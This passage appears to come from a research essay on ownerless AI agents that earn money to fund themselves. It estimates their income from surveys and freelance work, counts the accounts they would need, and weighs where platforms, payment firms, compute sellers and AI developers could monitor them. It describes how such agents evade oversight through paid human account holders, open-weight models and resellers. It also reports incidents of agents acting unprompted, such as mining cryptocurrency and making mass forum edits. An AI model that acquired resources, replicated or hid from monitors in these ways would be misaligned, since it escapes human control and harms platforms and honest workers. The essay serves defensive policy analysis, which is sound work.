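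The usual proposal for lawful agents is to identify both the person and the software. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review, a report for the FCA, calls for separate digital identities for the agent and the person who grants it authority, and for people to be able to limit and withdraw that authority. The UK does not yet define an agent's identity. The FCA plans a framework that covers agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

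Regulators and banks have mostly worried about agents that misuse a customer's money. In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a US banking conference in November discussed how a bank can see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized. US lawmakers discussed agents and stablecoins in September, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) argues that the financial system needs to know who sent an agent and who is responsible for it.

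An agent with no owner isn't acting on anyone's behalf, so no customer can complain that it overspent. Requiring every agent to name a responsible person would at least give banks a clear reason to refuse an ownerless one. But financial rules apply mainly to financial firms. A company that rents out servers for stablecoins may not count as a financial firm, and an agent that earned stablecoins could pay it without using a bank.

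## Estimating how much an agent could earn before it is caught

An agent that can receive and spend money still has to earn more than it costs to run. Nobody has published the finances of an ownerless agent, so any estimate has to combine known prices with assumptions. On fairly generous assumptions, platform work could cover the costs of one agent that is cheap to run, but not those of thousands without drawing attention.

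### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues say that an agent funds itself when

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{servers}} + C_{\text{fees}} + C_{\text{failures}}$$

The left side, $\mathbb{E}[R]$, is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools, rented computers and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries.

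These costs vary a lot. Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5, or $720 for 30 days of nonstop use. OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day comes to $450 over the same period. Costs depend heavily on how often the agent acts. Masumori and colleagues put each of sami's early wake-ups at a few cents. If each wake-up costs three cents, waking every five minutes costs $8.64 a day, while waking once an hour costs $0.72.

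Revenue can be very low. Qu and colleagues mention a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. If running the agent cost $1 an hour, a week of nonstop operation would have cost $168, leaving a profit of about $32.

The condition leaves out some costs of platform work, such as the platform's commission and the price of replacing a closed account. It is also a little too weak, because an agent needs a regular surplus to last. If its income only matches its costs on average, and it has limited savings and cannot borrow, a run of bad months will eventually bankrupt it.

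### How long an account lasts

Suppose that each task carries the same chance, $d$, of getting the account closed before the platform pays for that task. The chance of completing exactly $n$ paid tasks first is $(1-d)^n d$, so the expected number is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} n(1-d)^n d = \frac{1-d}{d}$$

At $d$ = 5%, an account completes 19 paid tasks on average, and at 1% it completes 99. A few long-lived accounts raise these averages, so at 5%, about half of all accounts would close after 13 paid tasks or fewer.

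If each task pays $w$ and costs $c$ to attempt, the expected profit from one account is

$$V = \frac{(1-d)w - c}{d}$$

The agent can't afford to pay more than $V$ for an account, whether the money goes to a willing account holder or to someone who sells accounts.

### A survey agent

We assume that a survey pays $1.25, as Xu and Malkin's did, and that the agent's target is $450 a month, enough to cover OpenLife's allowance. The running costs in the table are close to those of three commercial agents that Rilla and colleagues tested, and the closure rates are assumptions.

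| Running cost per survey | Chance of closure per survey | Paid surveys per account | Profit per account | Accounts needed a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 5% | 19 | $22.75 | 20 |
| $0.05 | 1% | 99 | $118.75 | 4 |
| $0.50 | 5% | 19 | $13.75 | 33 |
| $0.50 | 1% | 99 | $73.75 | 6 |
| $1.81 | 5% | 19 | −$12.45 | Never breaks even |
| $1.81 | 1% | 99 | −$57.25 | Never breaks even |

At $1.81, the cost of the most expensive agent, every survey loses money, so an account that lasts longer only loses more.

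Computing is a minor constraint for the cheap agents. Cutting the running cost from $0.05 to nothing would reduce the number of accounts needed at a 5% closure rate only from 20 to 19. The agent would attempt about 400 surveys a month. Even if each took ten minutes, about as long as the slowest open agent took, one computer could finish them in 66 hours, or about a tenth of the month.

Verified accounts are much harder to get. To get 20 a month, the agent would need the documents and faces of 20 new people, for an expected profit of $22.75 per account. If each account cost $10 (an assumption), the agent would need 35 a month, and at $23 it would expect to lose money on each one. A cooperative account holder would probably want more than that to pass a face scan.

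The supply of surveys is another limit. The Prolific workers whose records Sehgal and colleagues examined made about 1,750 submissions each over 39 months, or roughly 45 a month. Many probably joined partway through, so their true monthly rate was higher. But at 45 a month, an agent would need more than eight accounts at once to complete 375 surveys in a month, even if Prolific never closed any of them. An agent could use fewer accounts by completing more surveys on each, but each account would then look less like an ordinary participant's.

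A realistic closure rate is hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues' text detector caught 27.7% of agents. If a platform used it on every survey and closed an account after four flags, the average agent would last about 14 surveys, similar to a closure rate of 7%. If the only check were a random face scan after one survey in 500, the average account would complete 499 paid surveys and earn about $600. Real platforms combine several checks, and when the risk of closure from each is small, the total risk is roughly their sum.

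A constant detection rate is also a simplification. Platforms may watch new accounts more closely, and evidence against an account accumulates over time. Platforms can catch accounts run by the same software all at once, in which case an agent with ten accounts would lose all its income on the same day.

Holding back payments works best when the platform also detects agents quickly. Suppose a closed account forfeits its last 10 payments. At a 5% closure rate, the expected number of paid surveys per account falls from 19 to about 11, and the agent needs 34 accounts a month instead of 20. At a 1% closure rate, it still needs only about four.

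### What the Remote Labor Index implies about income

Freelance jobs pay far more than surveys, but agents fail most of them. The average project in the Remote Labor Index was worth $632.60, and the median was $200. When the index launched, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the available money.

The gap arises because agents succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Manus's six successes were worth about $287 each, less than half the average project value. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned $210 from two successes, or about $105 each. Multiplying an agent's success rate by the average project value would therefore greatly overstate its income.

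The July 2026 results for newer models give success rates but not earnings, so the table estimates what each model would earn per attempted project, assuming first that its successes are worth as much as Manus's and then that they are worth the average. The last column shows the most that the testers let each agent spend on a project, from Scale Labs for Manus and the Center for AI Safety for the others.

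| Agent | Success rate | Income per attempt, at $287 per success | Income per attempt, at $632.60 per success | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $7 | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $18 | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $24 | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $45 | $100 | $150 |

An agent that took on every kind of project and spent up to the limit would nearly always lose money. Only Opus 4.8 would make a profit, of about $3 a project on the generous assumption. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects would not reach them. Fable 5 would make a profit on the less generous assumption if it spent under $45 a project, before the cost of finding clients.

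### A freelance agent

A more realistic agent would specialize in jobs it does well. Calculating its earnings per project suits most of this market, since clients on Freelancer.com posted 2.7 times as many fixed-price jobs as hourly ones between 2021 and 2024, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). The example below uses these inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a job, $v$ | $200 | Median project in the Remote Labor Index |
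| Platform's commission, $f$ | 10% | Assumption |
| Chance that a proposal wins the job, $b$ | 3% | Assumption; the median RentAHuman offer drew 29 applications |
| Chance that the client accepts the work, $q$ | 80% | Assumption for an agent that chooses its jobs well |
| Cost of doing a job, $c$ | $50 | Usual spending limit in the July 2026 tests |
| Cost of a proposal, $a$ | $0.50 | Assumption |

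The expected profit per proposal is

$$b\,[\,q v (1-f) - c\,] - a$$

The agent receives an average of $144 for each job it wins, after commission and allowing for clients who refuse to pay. It spends $50 doing the job and about $17 writing the 33 or so proposals needed to win it. That leaves $77 a job, so to earn $450 a month the agent needs about six jobs, which takes 194 proposals. The next table changes one input at a time. All the changed values are assumptions except Fable 5's success rate and its $150 spending limit.

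| Change | Proposals needed a month |
|---|---|
| No change | 194 |
| Proposals win 10% of the time | 51 |
| Proposals win 1% of the time | 1,023 |
| Clients accept 60% of the work | 363 |
| Clients accept 15.8%, Fable 5's overall rate | Never breaks even |
| A job costs $10 to do | 128 |
| A job costs $150 to do | Never breaks even |
| Commission is 20% | 245 |
| A job pays $100 | About 2,800 |

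Doubling the commission makes little difference, but halving the price eliminates nearly all of the agent's profit, because its costs stay the same while its income falls. The success rate matters just as much as the price. If clients rarely pay the agent, it loses money on the average job, so writing better proposals would increase its losses by winning it more jobs.

Account closures are much less of a problem here than with surveys. Suppose each job has a 5% chance of ending with the account closed and the job unpaid, the higher of the two rates in the survey example. An established account would earn about $1,400 before it closed, roughly 60 times as much as a survey account. At six jobs a month, it would last more than three months. An agent could afford to pay a helper quite well for such an account, so the main limits on the agent's income would be finding clients and satisfying them.

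### Starting without reviews

The 3% chance of winning is probably too high for a new account with no reviews. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated gig market that gives some idea of how much a newcomer might have to cut its price. The platform ranks bids by a score, to which it adds some random noise:

$$U = \frac{r^{0.6}}{x^{0.4}}$$

Here $r$ is the worker's reputation, from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the bid as a share of the client's budget. If a newcomer has a reputation of 0.5 and an established rival has 0.9 (both assumptions), the newcomer has to bid about 41% of the rival's price to get the same score. The simulated market also makes entry easier by starting newcomers at the community's average reputation instead of with an empty profile.

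Simulated workers that bid lower won a larger share of their bids but did not earn much more. GPT-OSS-120B asked for an average of 55% of the budget on the jobs it won, won 93% of its bids, and earned $727. GPT-5 asked for 74%, won 59%, and earned $703. These win rates can't be applied to a real marketplace because only ten workers competed for 16 jobs in each round.

Suppose that, until five clients have accepted its work, a new freelance agent sends 20 proposals a day, wins only 1% of them, and charges half price (all assumptions). It would need 625 proposals, which would take a month. It would lose about $175 in that time, and OpenLife's allowance would use up another $469. An agent that began with OpenLife's $600 would run out of money just before it had its five reviews.

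An established agent could also run out of money. In about 15% of months, an agent that sent 194 proposals would receive two payments or fewer. With two payments it would end the month about $350 short, so it would need savings to cover a couple of bad months in a row.

### Falling demand for easy jobs

The $200 job in the example is in the part of the market that AI has hit hardest. A Chinese analysis of freelance data, 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports that Upwork's management acknowledged that AI had clearly affected contracts of $500 or less in the first quarter of 2026. Clients who used to pay for a simple translation or poster can now make one themselves with a chatbot.

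Entry-level projects on Upwork fell the most, by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. According to the data company Vollna, writing projects fell 32% in 2025, IT and networking projects 27%, and translation projects 20%. In the example, these declines in the number of jobs would lower the chance of winning one.

Prices are falling too, even where demand is growing. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13% less. If the price in the freelance example also fell by 13%, to $174, the agent would need to send 256 proposals a month instead of 194, about a third more.

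Larger projects look more promising. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared Upwork job posts that involve AI with other posts of the same type and month, and found that the AI-related posts had fixed-price budgets about 52% larger. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, and a posted budget can differ from what the client pays. But the finding fits the decline in small jobs.

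If the example's price rose by 52%, to $304, the agent would need only about 99 proposals a month. But Chin and colleagues also found that AI-related posts combine tasks that clients less often requested together in the past, which may make the jobs harder for an agent to complete. If the share of work that clients accept fell from 80% to an assumed 50%, the agent would need 214 proposals, more than in the original example.

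Much of the remaining demand is for work that people can't easily get from a chatbot. Content writing accounts for 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled but about 1.3% of Upwork posts, and the number of those posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. This hurts an agent's earning prospects, because clients are most likely to stop paying for the jobs that a cheap model does best.

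Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, summarizes a Guardian report that listings for repairing bad AI work rose 87%, though freelancers complain that clients offer too little for it. An agent might also struggle with this work, since models are poor at noticing faults in their own output.

### From one agent to thousands

The next table compares what different operations would need each month, using the $0.05 survey agent and the original freelance example. The frugal agent wakes about once an hour, at an assumed cost of $2 a day. Prices for rented GPUs (the processors that run AI models) vary, so the table assumes $3 an hour for each of the eight high-end GPUs in a server. METR's concern about rogue replication is a large population of agents, which the table represents as 1,000 servers. This number is an assumption, not METR's threshold.

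| Operation | Monthly cost | Survey accounts, 5% closure | Survey accounts, 1% closure | Freelance jobs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frugal agent | $60 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent on OpenLife's allowance | $450 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| One agent at $1 an hour, nonstop | $720 | 32 | 6 | 9 |
| One server with eight GPUs | $17,280 | 760 | 146 | 223 |
| 1,000 such servers | $17.3 million | 760,000 | 146,000 | 223,000 |

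The frugal agent is the hardest to notice. It needs about 50 surveys a month, close to the 45 that Prolific's workers averaged, so one willing account holder could support it for some time without the account looking unusually busy. But it would have very little money for anything else. It could not do freelance work that costs $50 a job without first saving up, and it would have to rely on a cheap model, which makes mistakes more likely.

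The agent would struggle to pay for even one GPU server. At a 5% closure rate, it would need about 25 new identities every day, and somebody would probably notice the purchases even if the platforms missed the accounts. Freelancing would require 223 jobs a month, or more than seven a day, whereas the 49,610 Upwork freelancers in a study described by SmarterArticles completed about 46 contracts each in more than five years. The agent would have to spread its work over many accounts, each of which would be slow to get started.

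An agent may not need such a server. The open survey agents ran on a single computer, and an agent that rents access to a model pays only for what it uses. The agent would need a server to run a large open-weight model out of its developer's sight, or to run many copies at once.

Labor platforms couldn't quietly support 1,000 servers. The agent would need to win 223,000 jobs a month, which is about six times as much work as all 49,610 of those freelancers did together. Sales to other software wouldn't be enough either, at least in mid-2026. Jin and colleagues counted $639,000 in x402 payments on the blockchain Base over 30 days. If one operation had received all of that money, it could have rented 37 servers.

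Even these figures are too favorable to a large operation, because they are calculated as if the thousandth copy earned as much as the first. Copies with the same skills would apply for the same jobs and undercut each other. In the market that Chiu and colleagues simulated, prices kept falling when workers could see the previous round's winning bids. Letting each worker take more jobs at once also concentrated work among those with the best reputations, especially when all the jobs needed the same skill. One account with a strong reputation might therefore make a lot of money while hundreds of newer copies cost more than they earned.

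## Choosing where to monitor

A chokepoint is a step that most ways of earning money must pass through and where some organization can see or stop the activity. The table compares five chokepoints that could matter for an ownerless agent.

| Chokepoint | What it can see | Main ways around it | Cost to honest workers | Duty to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor platforms | Log-ins, messages, work done on the site, payouts | Willing account holders; direct clients; marketplaces that admit agents | Closed accounts and lost wages | Tax and sanctions rules, but nothing on agents |
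| Identity-verification firms | Documents, faces, the devices that sent them | Willing account holders; sites without checks | Stored face data; wrongly failed checks | Mostly contracts with platforms |
| Payment firms and stablecoin issuers | Names, amounts and destinations, or public wallet records | Willing account holders; for banks, work paid in cryptocurrency | Delayed or frozen money | Money laundering and sanctions rules, still incomplete for US stablecoin issuers |
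| Sellers of computing | Billing details, network traffic, hours of use | A computer the agent already has; resellers; providers abroad | Little, unless they rent servers | Sanctions rules; identity records in some countries |
| AI developers | Requests to the models they run | Open-weight models; resellers | Less privacy; a mistaken ban from a work tool | Some must report serious safety incidents, but not look for agents that earn |

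Labor platforms have the fullest view of an account because they hold its log-ins, messages and payouts. They can also delay a payment while somebody investigates. But freelance marketplaces have less reason to look for agents than survey panels do, because a marketplace earns its commission whoever does the work, while a panel loses customers if agents get in.

An identity-verification firm may serve several platforms, so it could notice the same face or phone used for accounts on all of them. But it deals with each worker for only a few minutes, and its contracts or privacy law may stop it from using one platform's data to help another.

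Payment firms have the clearest legal duties, but they have little to report when an agent earns its money honestly. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal obligations to the agent's assets, for example through a power to freeze or seize its funds, while people who help deploy the agent or profit from it would remain liable. This approach could give a stablecoin issuer grounds to act when no victim has complained.

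When a person willingly lets an agent use their accounts, the agent gets past the platform, the identity firm and the bank, because every name they check is correct. AI developers and companies that sell computing power still deal with the agent's own software, but they usually can't see where its money comes from.

### Why automation is a weaker sign than before

AI agents now act for millions of people, according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare sells tools for managing automated traffic, and much of that traffic probably comes from search engines and other crawlers that never open an account. Even so, the trend makes automation less useful as a warning sign.

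Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an ownerless agent, and such agents always show signs of automation. If 1% of honest accounts also show these signs, about one in 100 of the accounts that show them is ownerless. If half of honest accounts show them, about one in 5,000 is.

This signal remains usable on survey panels as long as honest participants obey the ban on agents, but it is already becoming less useful on freelance marketplaces that allow them.

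Blocking is becoming less practical too. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site could once refuse visitors who used a privacy service and ask them to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that sites can't do this when most of their visitors arrive through agents, but it doesn't say when that will happen.

### Who answers for the account?

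It may be more useful to ask who is responsible for the account, since an ownerless agent has to borrow or invent a name.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal argument for asking this. It compares four ways of holding agents accountable: watching what they do, tracking their reputations, preventing harmful actions, and tracing actions to a legal person. Only tracing gives a victim someone to sue. It requires linking the action to an agent and the agent to a person or company. Website logs may link the action to the agent, but an ownerless agent has no person or company behind it.

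Many agents with owners also lack a clear record of whom they work for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes companies that can identify the agent at fault but not the person it was working for, because several people share an account or nobody recorded who requested the task. According to *AI Identity* (2026), only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A platform that asks who is behind an agent and gets no clear answer may therefore be dealing with a badly organized company.

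Investigators can also trace an account to the wrong person. He and colleagues warn about "straw" principals, real people who are not the ones responsible. Someone who rents an account to an agent fits this description, but can at least tell an investigator where they send the earnings.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) suggests that an organization dealing with software whose owner is unclear should check whatever evidence an agent presents and also limit consequential actions, whether or not it thinks an agent is involved. The limits could include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, or a way to undo the action. A labor platform could ask the verified person to confirm any payout to a new destination. This would take an honest worker a minute, but an agent would need its human helper each time.

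Qu and colleagues also discuss holding the agent itself responsible. The law could give it a limited legal status, so that a court could fine it and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They worry that people would use this status to shift blame for harm onto their agents. The status also wouldn't help with an agent that keeps its existence secret.

### How agents identify themselves

Several new standards let an agent show a website who runs it. The most widely used is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, it works like this:

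1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on a website it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address of the public key.
3. The site receiving the request fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can admit, limit or block traffic from that operator.

An ordinary request includes a line of text naming the software that sent it, but any program can copy that line. A signature is much harder to fake. If somebody steals a key, the operator's only remedy is to remove the public key from its website, and other sites may keep trusting the stolen key until they next check.

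Adoption of request signing is growing but patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Google now signs some of its agent's requests, and Amazon's service for running agents signs browser traffic. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on the same method for purchases. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Web Bot Auth, a protocol for this signing, as a working draft in September 2026.

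Meta apparently began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12, according to Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Segura found few signed requests and concluded that sites still needed to examine visitors' browsers as well.

A signature from a large operator such as OpenAI or Meta covers everyone who uses its agent. Cloudflare has therefore introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive user without blocking the rest. It has also announced a coalition to develop standards for showing whom an agent works for, but hasn't named the members.

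According to Mao and colleagues, ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would add identity checks, spending limits and a way to withdraw an agent's permission to pay. Few people were using it in early 2026. Identity is also optional for the agent wallets that Cloudflare announced in August (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

China has built a national system that ties agents to real people without revealing their names to businesses. According to He and colleagues, who include staff of the organizations behind the system, the Ministry of Public Security holds the verified identities, and the State Information Center, another government agency, holds the records linking agents to pseudonyms. To name an agent's owner, a legal authority has to compel both agencies. Owners' privacy therefore depends on the agencies staying separate,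 and a state that can compel both can identify any owner. The developers scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026.

### Agents that stay silent

None of these standards reveals an agent that doesn't sign its requests. A valid signature shows which operator sent a request, but an unsigned request could come from a person, an old program or an agent that hides what it is. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) notes that a site can't distinguish an unidentified agent using a customer's real log-in from a malicious bot. Loosemore adds that if the agent runs in the customer's own browser, the site may not be able to distinguish it from the customer either.

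Lawful agents often don't tell people that they are AI. Of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and six used settings that made their traffic look like a person's. One product, Browser Use, advertised that it could browse "like a human".

Websites also give developers a reason not to identify their agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Muse, even though ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests to identify itself. If signing only makes an agent easier to block, developers gain little from it.

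An ownerless agent could even sign its requests if it had a website for its public key, but the signature would prove only that the same operator had returned. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the broader point that knowing who is making a request doesn't tell a site whether to allow it. Signatures can still help investigators indirectly, because if most lawful agents eventually sign, the remaining unsigned automation will be a smaller and more suspicious group.

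### What AI developers can see

An agent might work on ten labor platforms, none of which knows about its work on the others, but send every survey question and client message through one account with an AI developer. Almost all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies could monitor most commercial agents.

Developers look for misuse, and Anthropic's discovery of North Korean IT workers shows that they can find labor fraud. However, a government was behind those accounts.

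No developer has published a case of an agent quietly supporting itself on a labor platform without permission. The closest known case involves an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) reports that the agent began mining cryptocurrency without being told to, and that its behavior set off security alarms. Mining uses computing power to earn coins, so this could have produced income, but the account is secondhand and nobody was paying the agent for work.

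Other agents have earned money with their developers' approval. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. They observe that most such agents rely on one source of income, typically a joke cryptocurrency, so a single change in a platform's rules could cut off that income.

The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that none exists, because developers choose much of what the public learns. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns that the public descriptions often contain very little information.

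OpenAI has recently become more transparent. In September 2026 it published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four more, two of which it rated critical. It did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

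In another case exposed by outsiders, OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum since mid-May, according to researchers cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the edits because they resembled incidents it had already shared. Fortune (2026) adds that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks.

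Anyone who looked at the forum could see those edits. A customer's agent that answered surveys politely would attract much less attention, so a developer could easily miss it.

### Open-weight models

If an agent runs an open-weight model, the model's developer sees none of its requests. The server's provider may see network traffic and a monthly bill, but usually not the work itself. If the agent runs on a home computer, nobody may see even that. The open agents that Rilla and colleagues tested completed surveys on a single computer, so agents can already do simple work without a model developer or server provider being able to monitor them.

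Monitoring by model developers still matters for harder work. An agent that needs the best closed models to satisfy freelance clients has to send its requests to those models' developers, at least until an open-weight model can do the same job. Resellers make this monitoring even less effective. Qu and colleagues describe services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and a developer whose model is sold this way may see only the reseller's account.

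### Checks on customers who rent computers

Banks have to know who their customers are, but most companies that rent out servers have no equally strict duty. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

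Since 2022, India has required data centers, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record their customers' validated names and addresses and keep this information for at least five years. Several VPN companies removed their Indian servers in protest, arguing that the rule would destroy their customers' privacy.

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme that would require providers to identify only customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. This would exempt small customers, including ownerless agents. A threshold low enough to include those agents would also cover students, hobbyists and most small businesses. If agents could still rent a server through a helper or from a provider abroad, the lower threshold would mainly inconvenience these other customers.

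Providers could instead look for an agent copying itself. Qu and colleagues recommend monitoring unusual patterns in how software acquires computing resources. For example, an account might keep renting new machines, move the same files to each and abandon the old ones. Many ordinary companies add and remove servers automatically, so a provider would need to investigate before shutting anything down.

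Some providers are making it easier for agents to become customers. Since spring 2026, agents acting for people have been able to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a website address and publish software, according to Computerworld (2026). A person has to accept the terms of service first, but doesn't have to be involved after that.

This is convenient for developers, but it could also leave abandoned agents running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents credentials that expire and that they can't transfer. It also asks organizations to decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which somebody authorized it. Asking for a new confirmation once a year would be an easy way to find abandoned agents, but it wouldn't help with an agent that has a cooperative helper.

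### Following one group of accounts

Suppose one agent works through 12 willing account holders, with four accounts on each of three platforms. Each account earns $100 a month. The holders keep $20 each and send the rest through the same cryptocurrency exchange to the agent's wallet. The agent receives $960 a month and spends $450 of it on a server and a commercial model.

| Organization | What it sees alone | What the others' records would add |
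|---|---|---|
| Each labor platform | Four verified people with modest earnings | Eight accounts elsewhere send money to the same wallet |
| Identity-verification firm | Twelve genuine documents with matching faces | The twelve people's earnings end up in one place |
| Each bank | A few customers who send small earnings to an exchange | Customers of other banks do the same |
| Exchange | Twelve customers who send coins to one wallet | The money comes from labor platforms |
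| Stablecoin issuer | Small transfers into a wallet and payments out, without names | Who sent the money and how they earned it |
| Seller of computing | One customer who pays on time | Twelve people's wages pay the bill |
| AI developer | One account that does surveys for twelve people | Real people hold the platform accounts |

The exchange and the AI developer are in the best position to notice something without help from the others. But the exchange loses its advantage if the account holders use several exchanges, and the developer sees nothing if the agent uses an open-weight model. The public blockchain would still show the transfers into one wallet, but nobody would have a reason to look at that wallet among millions of others.

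Combined records would show that the wages of 12 apparently unrelated people pay for one computer, which is much stronger evidence than anything in their survey answers. But it doesn't prove that an agent has no owner. The 12 could belong to an agency that shares its tools or work for a person who runs bots, so an investigator would have to ask them who controls the wallet.

### Sharing records between companies

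Banks already share some information about suspicious customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects US financial institutions from liability when they follow its rules for sharing information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Labor platforms and cloud companies generally can't use it. In Britain, banks and other companies pool fraud records through a nonprofit called Cifas. A similar pool for labor platforms could reveal groups of linked accounts that no platform can see alone, and would make it harder for an agent that loses an account to start again elsewhere.

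Privacy is a serious objection because records that link an agent's accounts would also link honest people's accounts. A worker's surveys might reveal an illness, and their freelance profile might show that they are trying to leave their job. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) worries that standards for identifying agents could let companies connect a person's activities in the same way. Her example is a traveler who asks an agent to find a flight to a job interview, accommodate a medical condition, and keep their employer from finding out. Each company involved needs only part of that information.

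Separate pseudonyms for each site, like those in personhood credentials, would prevent this tracking but would also hide linked accounts. As a compromise, an independent body could compare scrambled records and tell the platforms only about suspicious groups of accounts. That body would need close supervision because its records would be valuable to advertisers, thieves and governments.

Cooperation between platforms also raises problems under competition law. If rival platforms agree to reject the same workers, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. Platforms could also use shared earnings records to hold down pay. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law. That reassurance applies more to technical information, such as the address of a malicious server, than to a list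 of people to turn away.

I worry most about platforms wrongly excluding honest workers. Suppose an honest worker has accounts on five platforms, each of which wrongly closes 1% of honest accounts, independently of the others. The worker has about a 5% chance of losing at least one account, but almost no chance of losing all five. If every platform automatically copied the others' closures, the chance of losing all five would rise to about 5%.

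Low-income workers would probably suffer the most. They are more likely to share a phone, computer or internet connection with relatives, which makes their accounts look linked. They also tend to have less saved to live on while they appeal.

The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses part of this problem. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also bars platforms from using automated systems to identify workers by searching a database of faces. Platforms can still compare a worker's face with that worker's own earlier photo. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

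Platforms would do less harm if they shared reasons to investigate a worker but each made its own decision. Workers should be able to see and correct their records, and old suspicions should expire. This would be slower than a shared blacklist, and some agents would get paid in the meantime. If an agent earns $100 a month on each account, I think protecting honest workers justifies the delay.

### Is it enough to limit scale?

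Qu and colleagues argue that platforms, cloud companies and governments can make self-supporting agents rarer, but that some could survive by spreading their operations across providers and countries and keeping their money in their own wallets. This seems right, because with open-weight models and willing account holders, no combination of the five chokepoints could stop every agent.

It doesn't follow that monitoring fails. An agent that lives on wages has to pay for its copies, so monitoring may only need to keep the average agent from funding a replacement. Let $m$ be an agent's monthly surplus, $T$ the number of months it lasts, and $K$ the cost of launching a copy. If it spends its whole surplus on copies, the average number it launches is

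$$r = \frac{mT}{K}$$

When $r$ is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and one agent leads to an expected total of $1/(1-r)$ agents, including itself. Suppose an agent saves $50 a month, lasts six months and needs $600, the starting balance in the OpenLife trial, to launch a copy. Then $r$ is 0.5, and the expected total is two agents. The population would still shrink if defenders took almost a year to find each agent.

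That result is encouraging but depends heavily on the assumptions. If a copy cost $100 to launch, defenders would have less than two months. Better models would also raise the surplus, and an agent that stole computing power would avoid most of the cost. Payout delays and early account closures help because they reduce both the surplus and the time an agent lasts.

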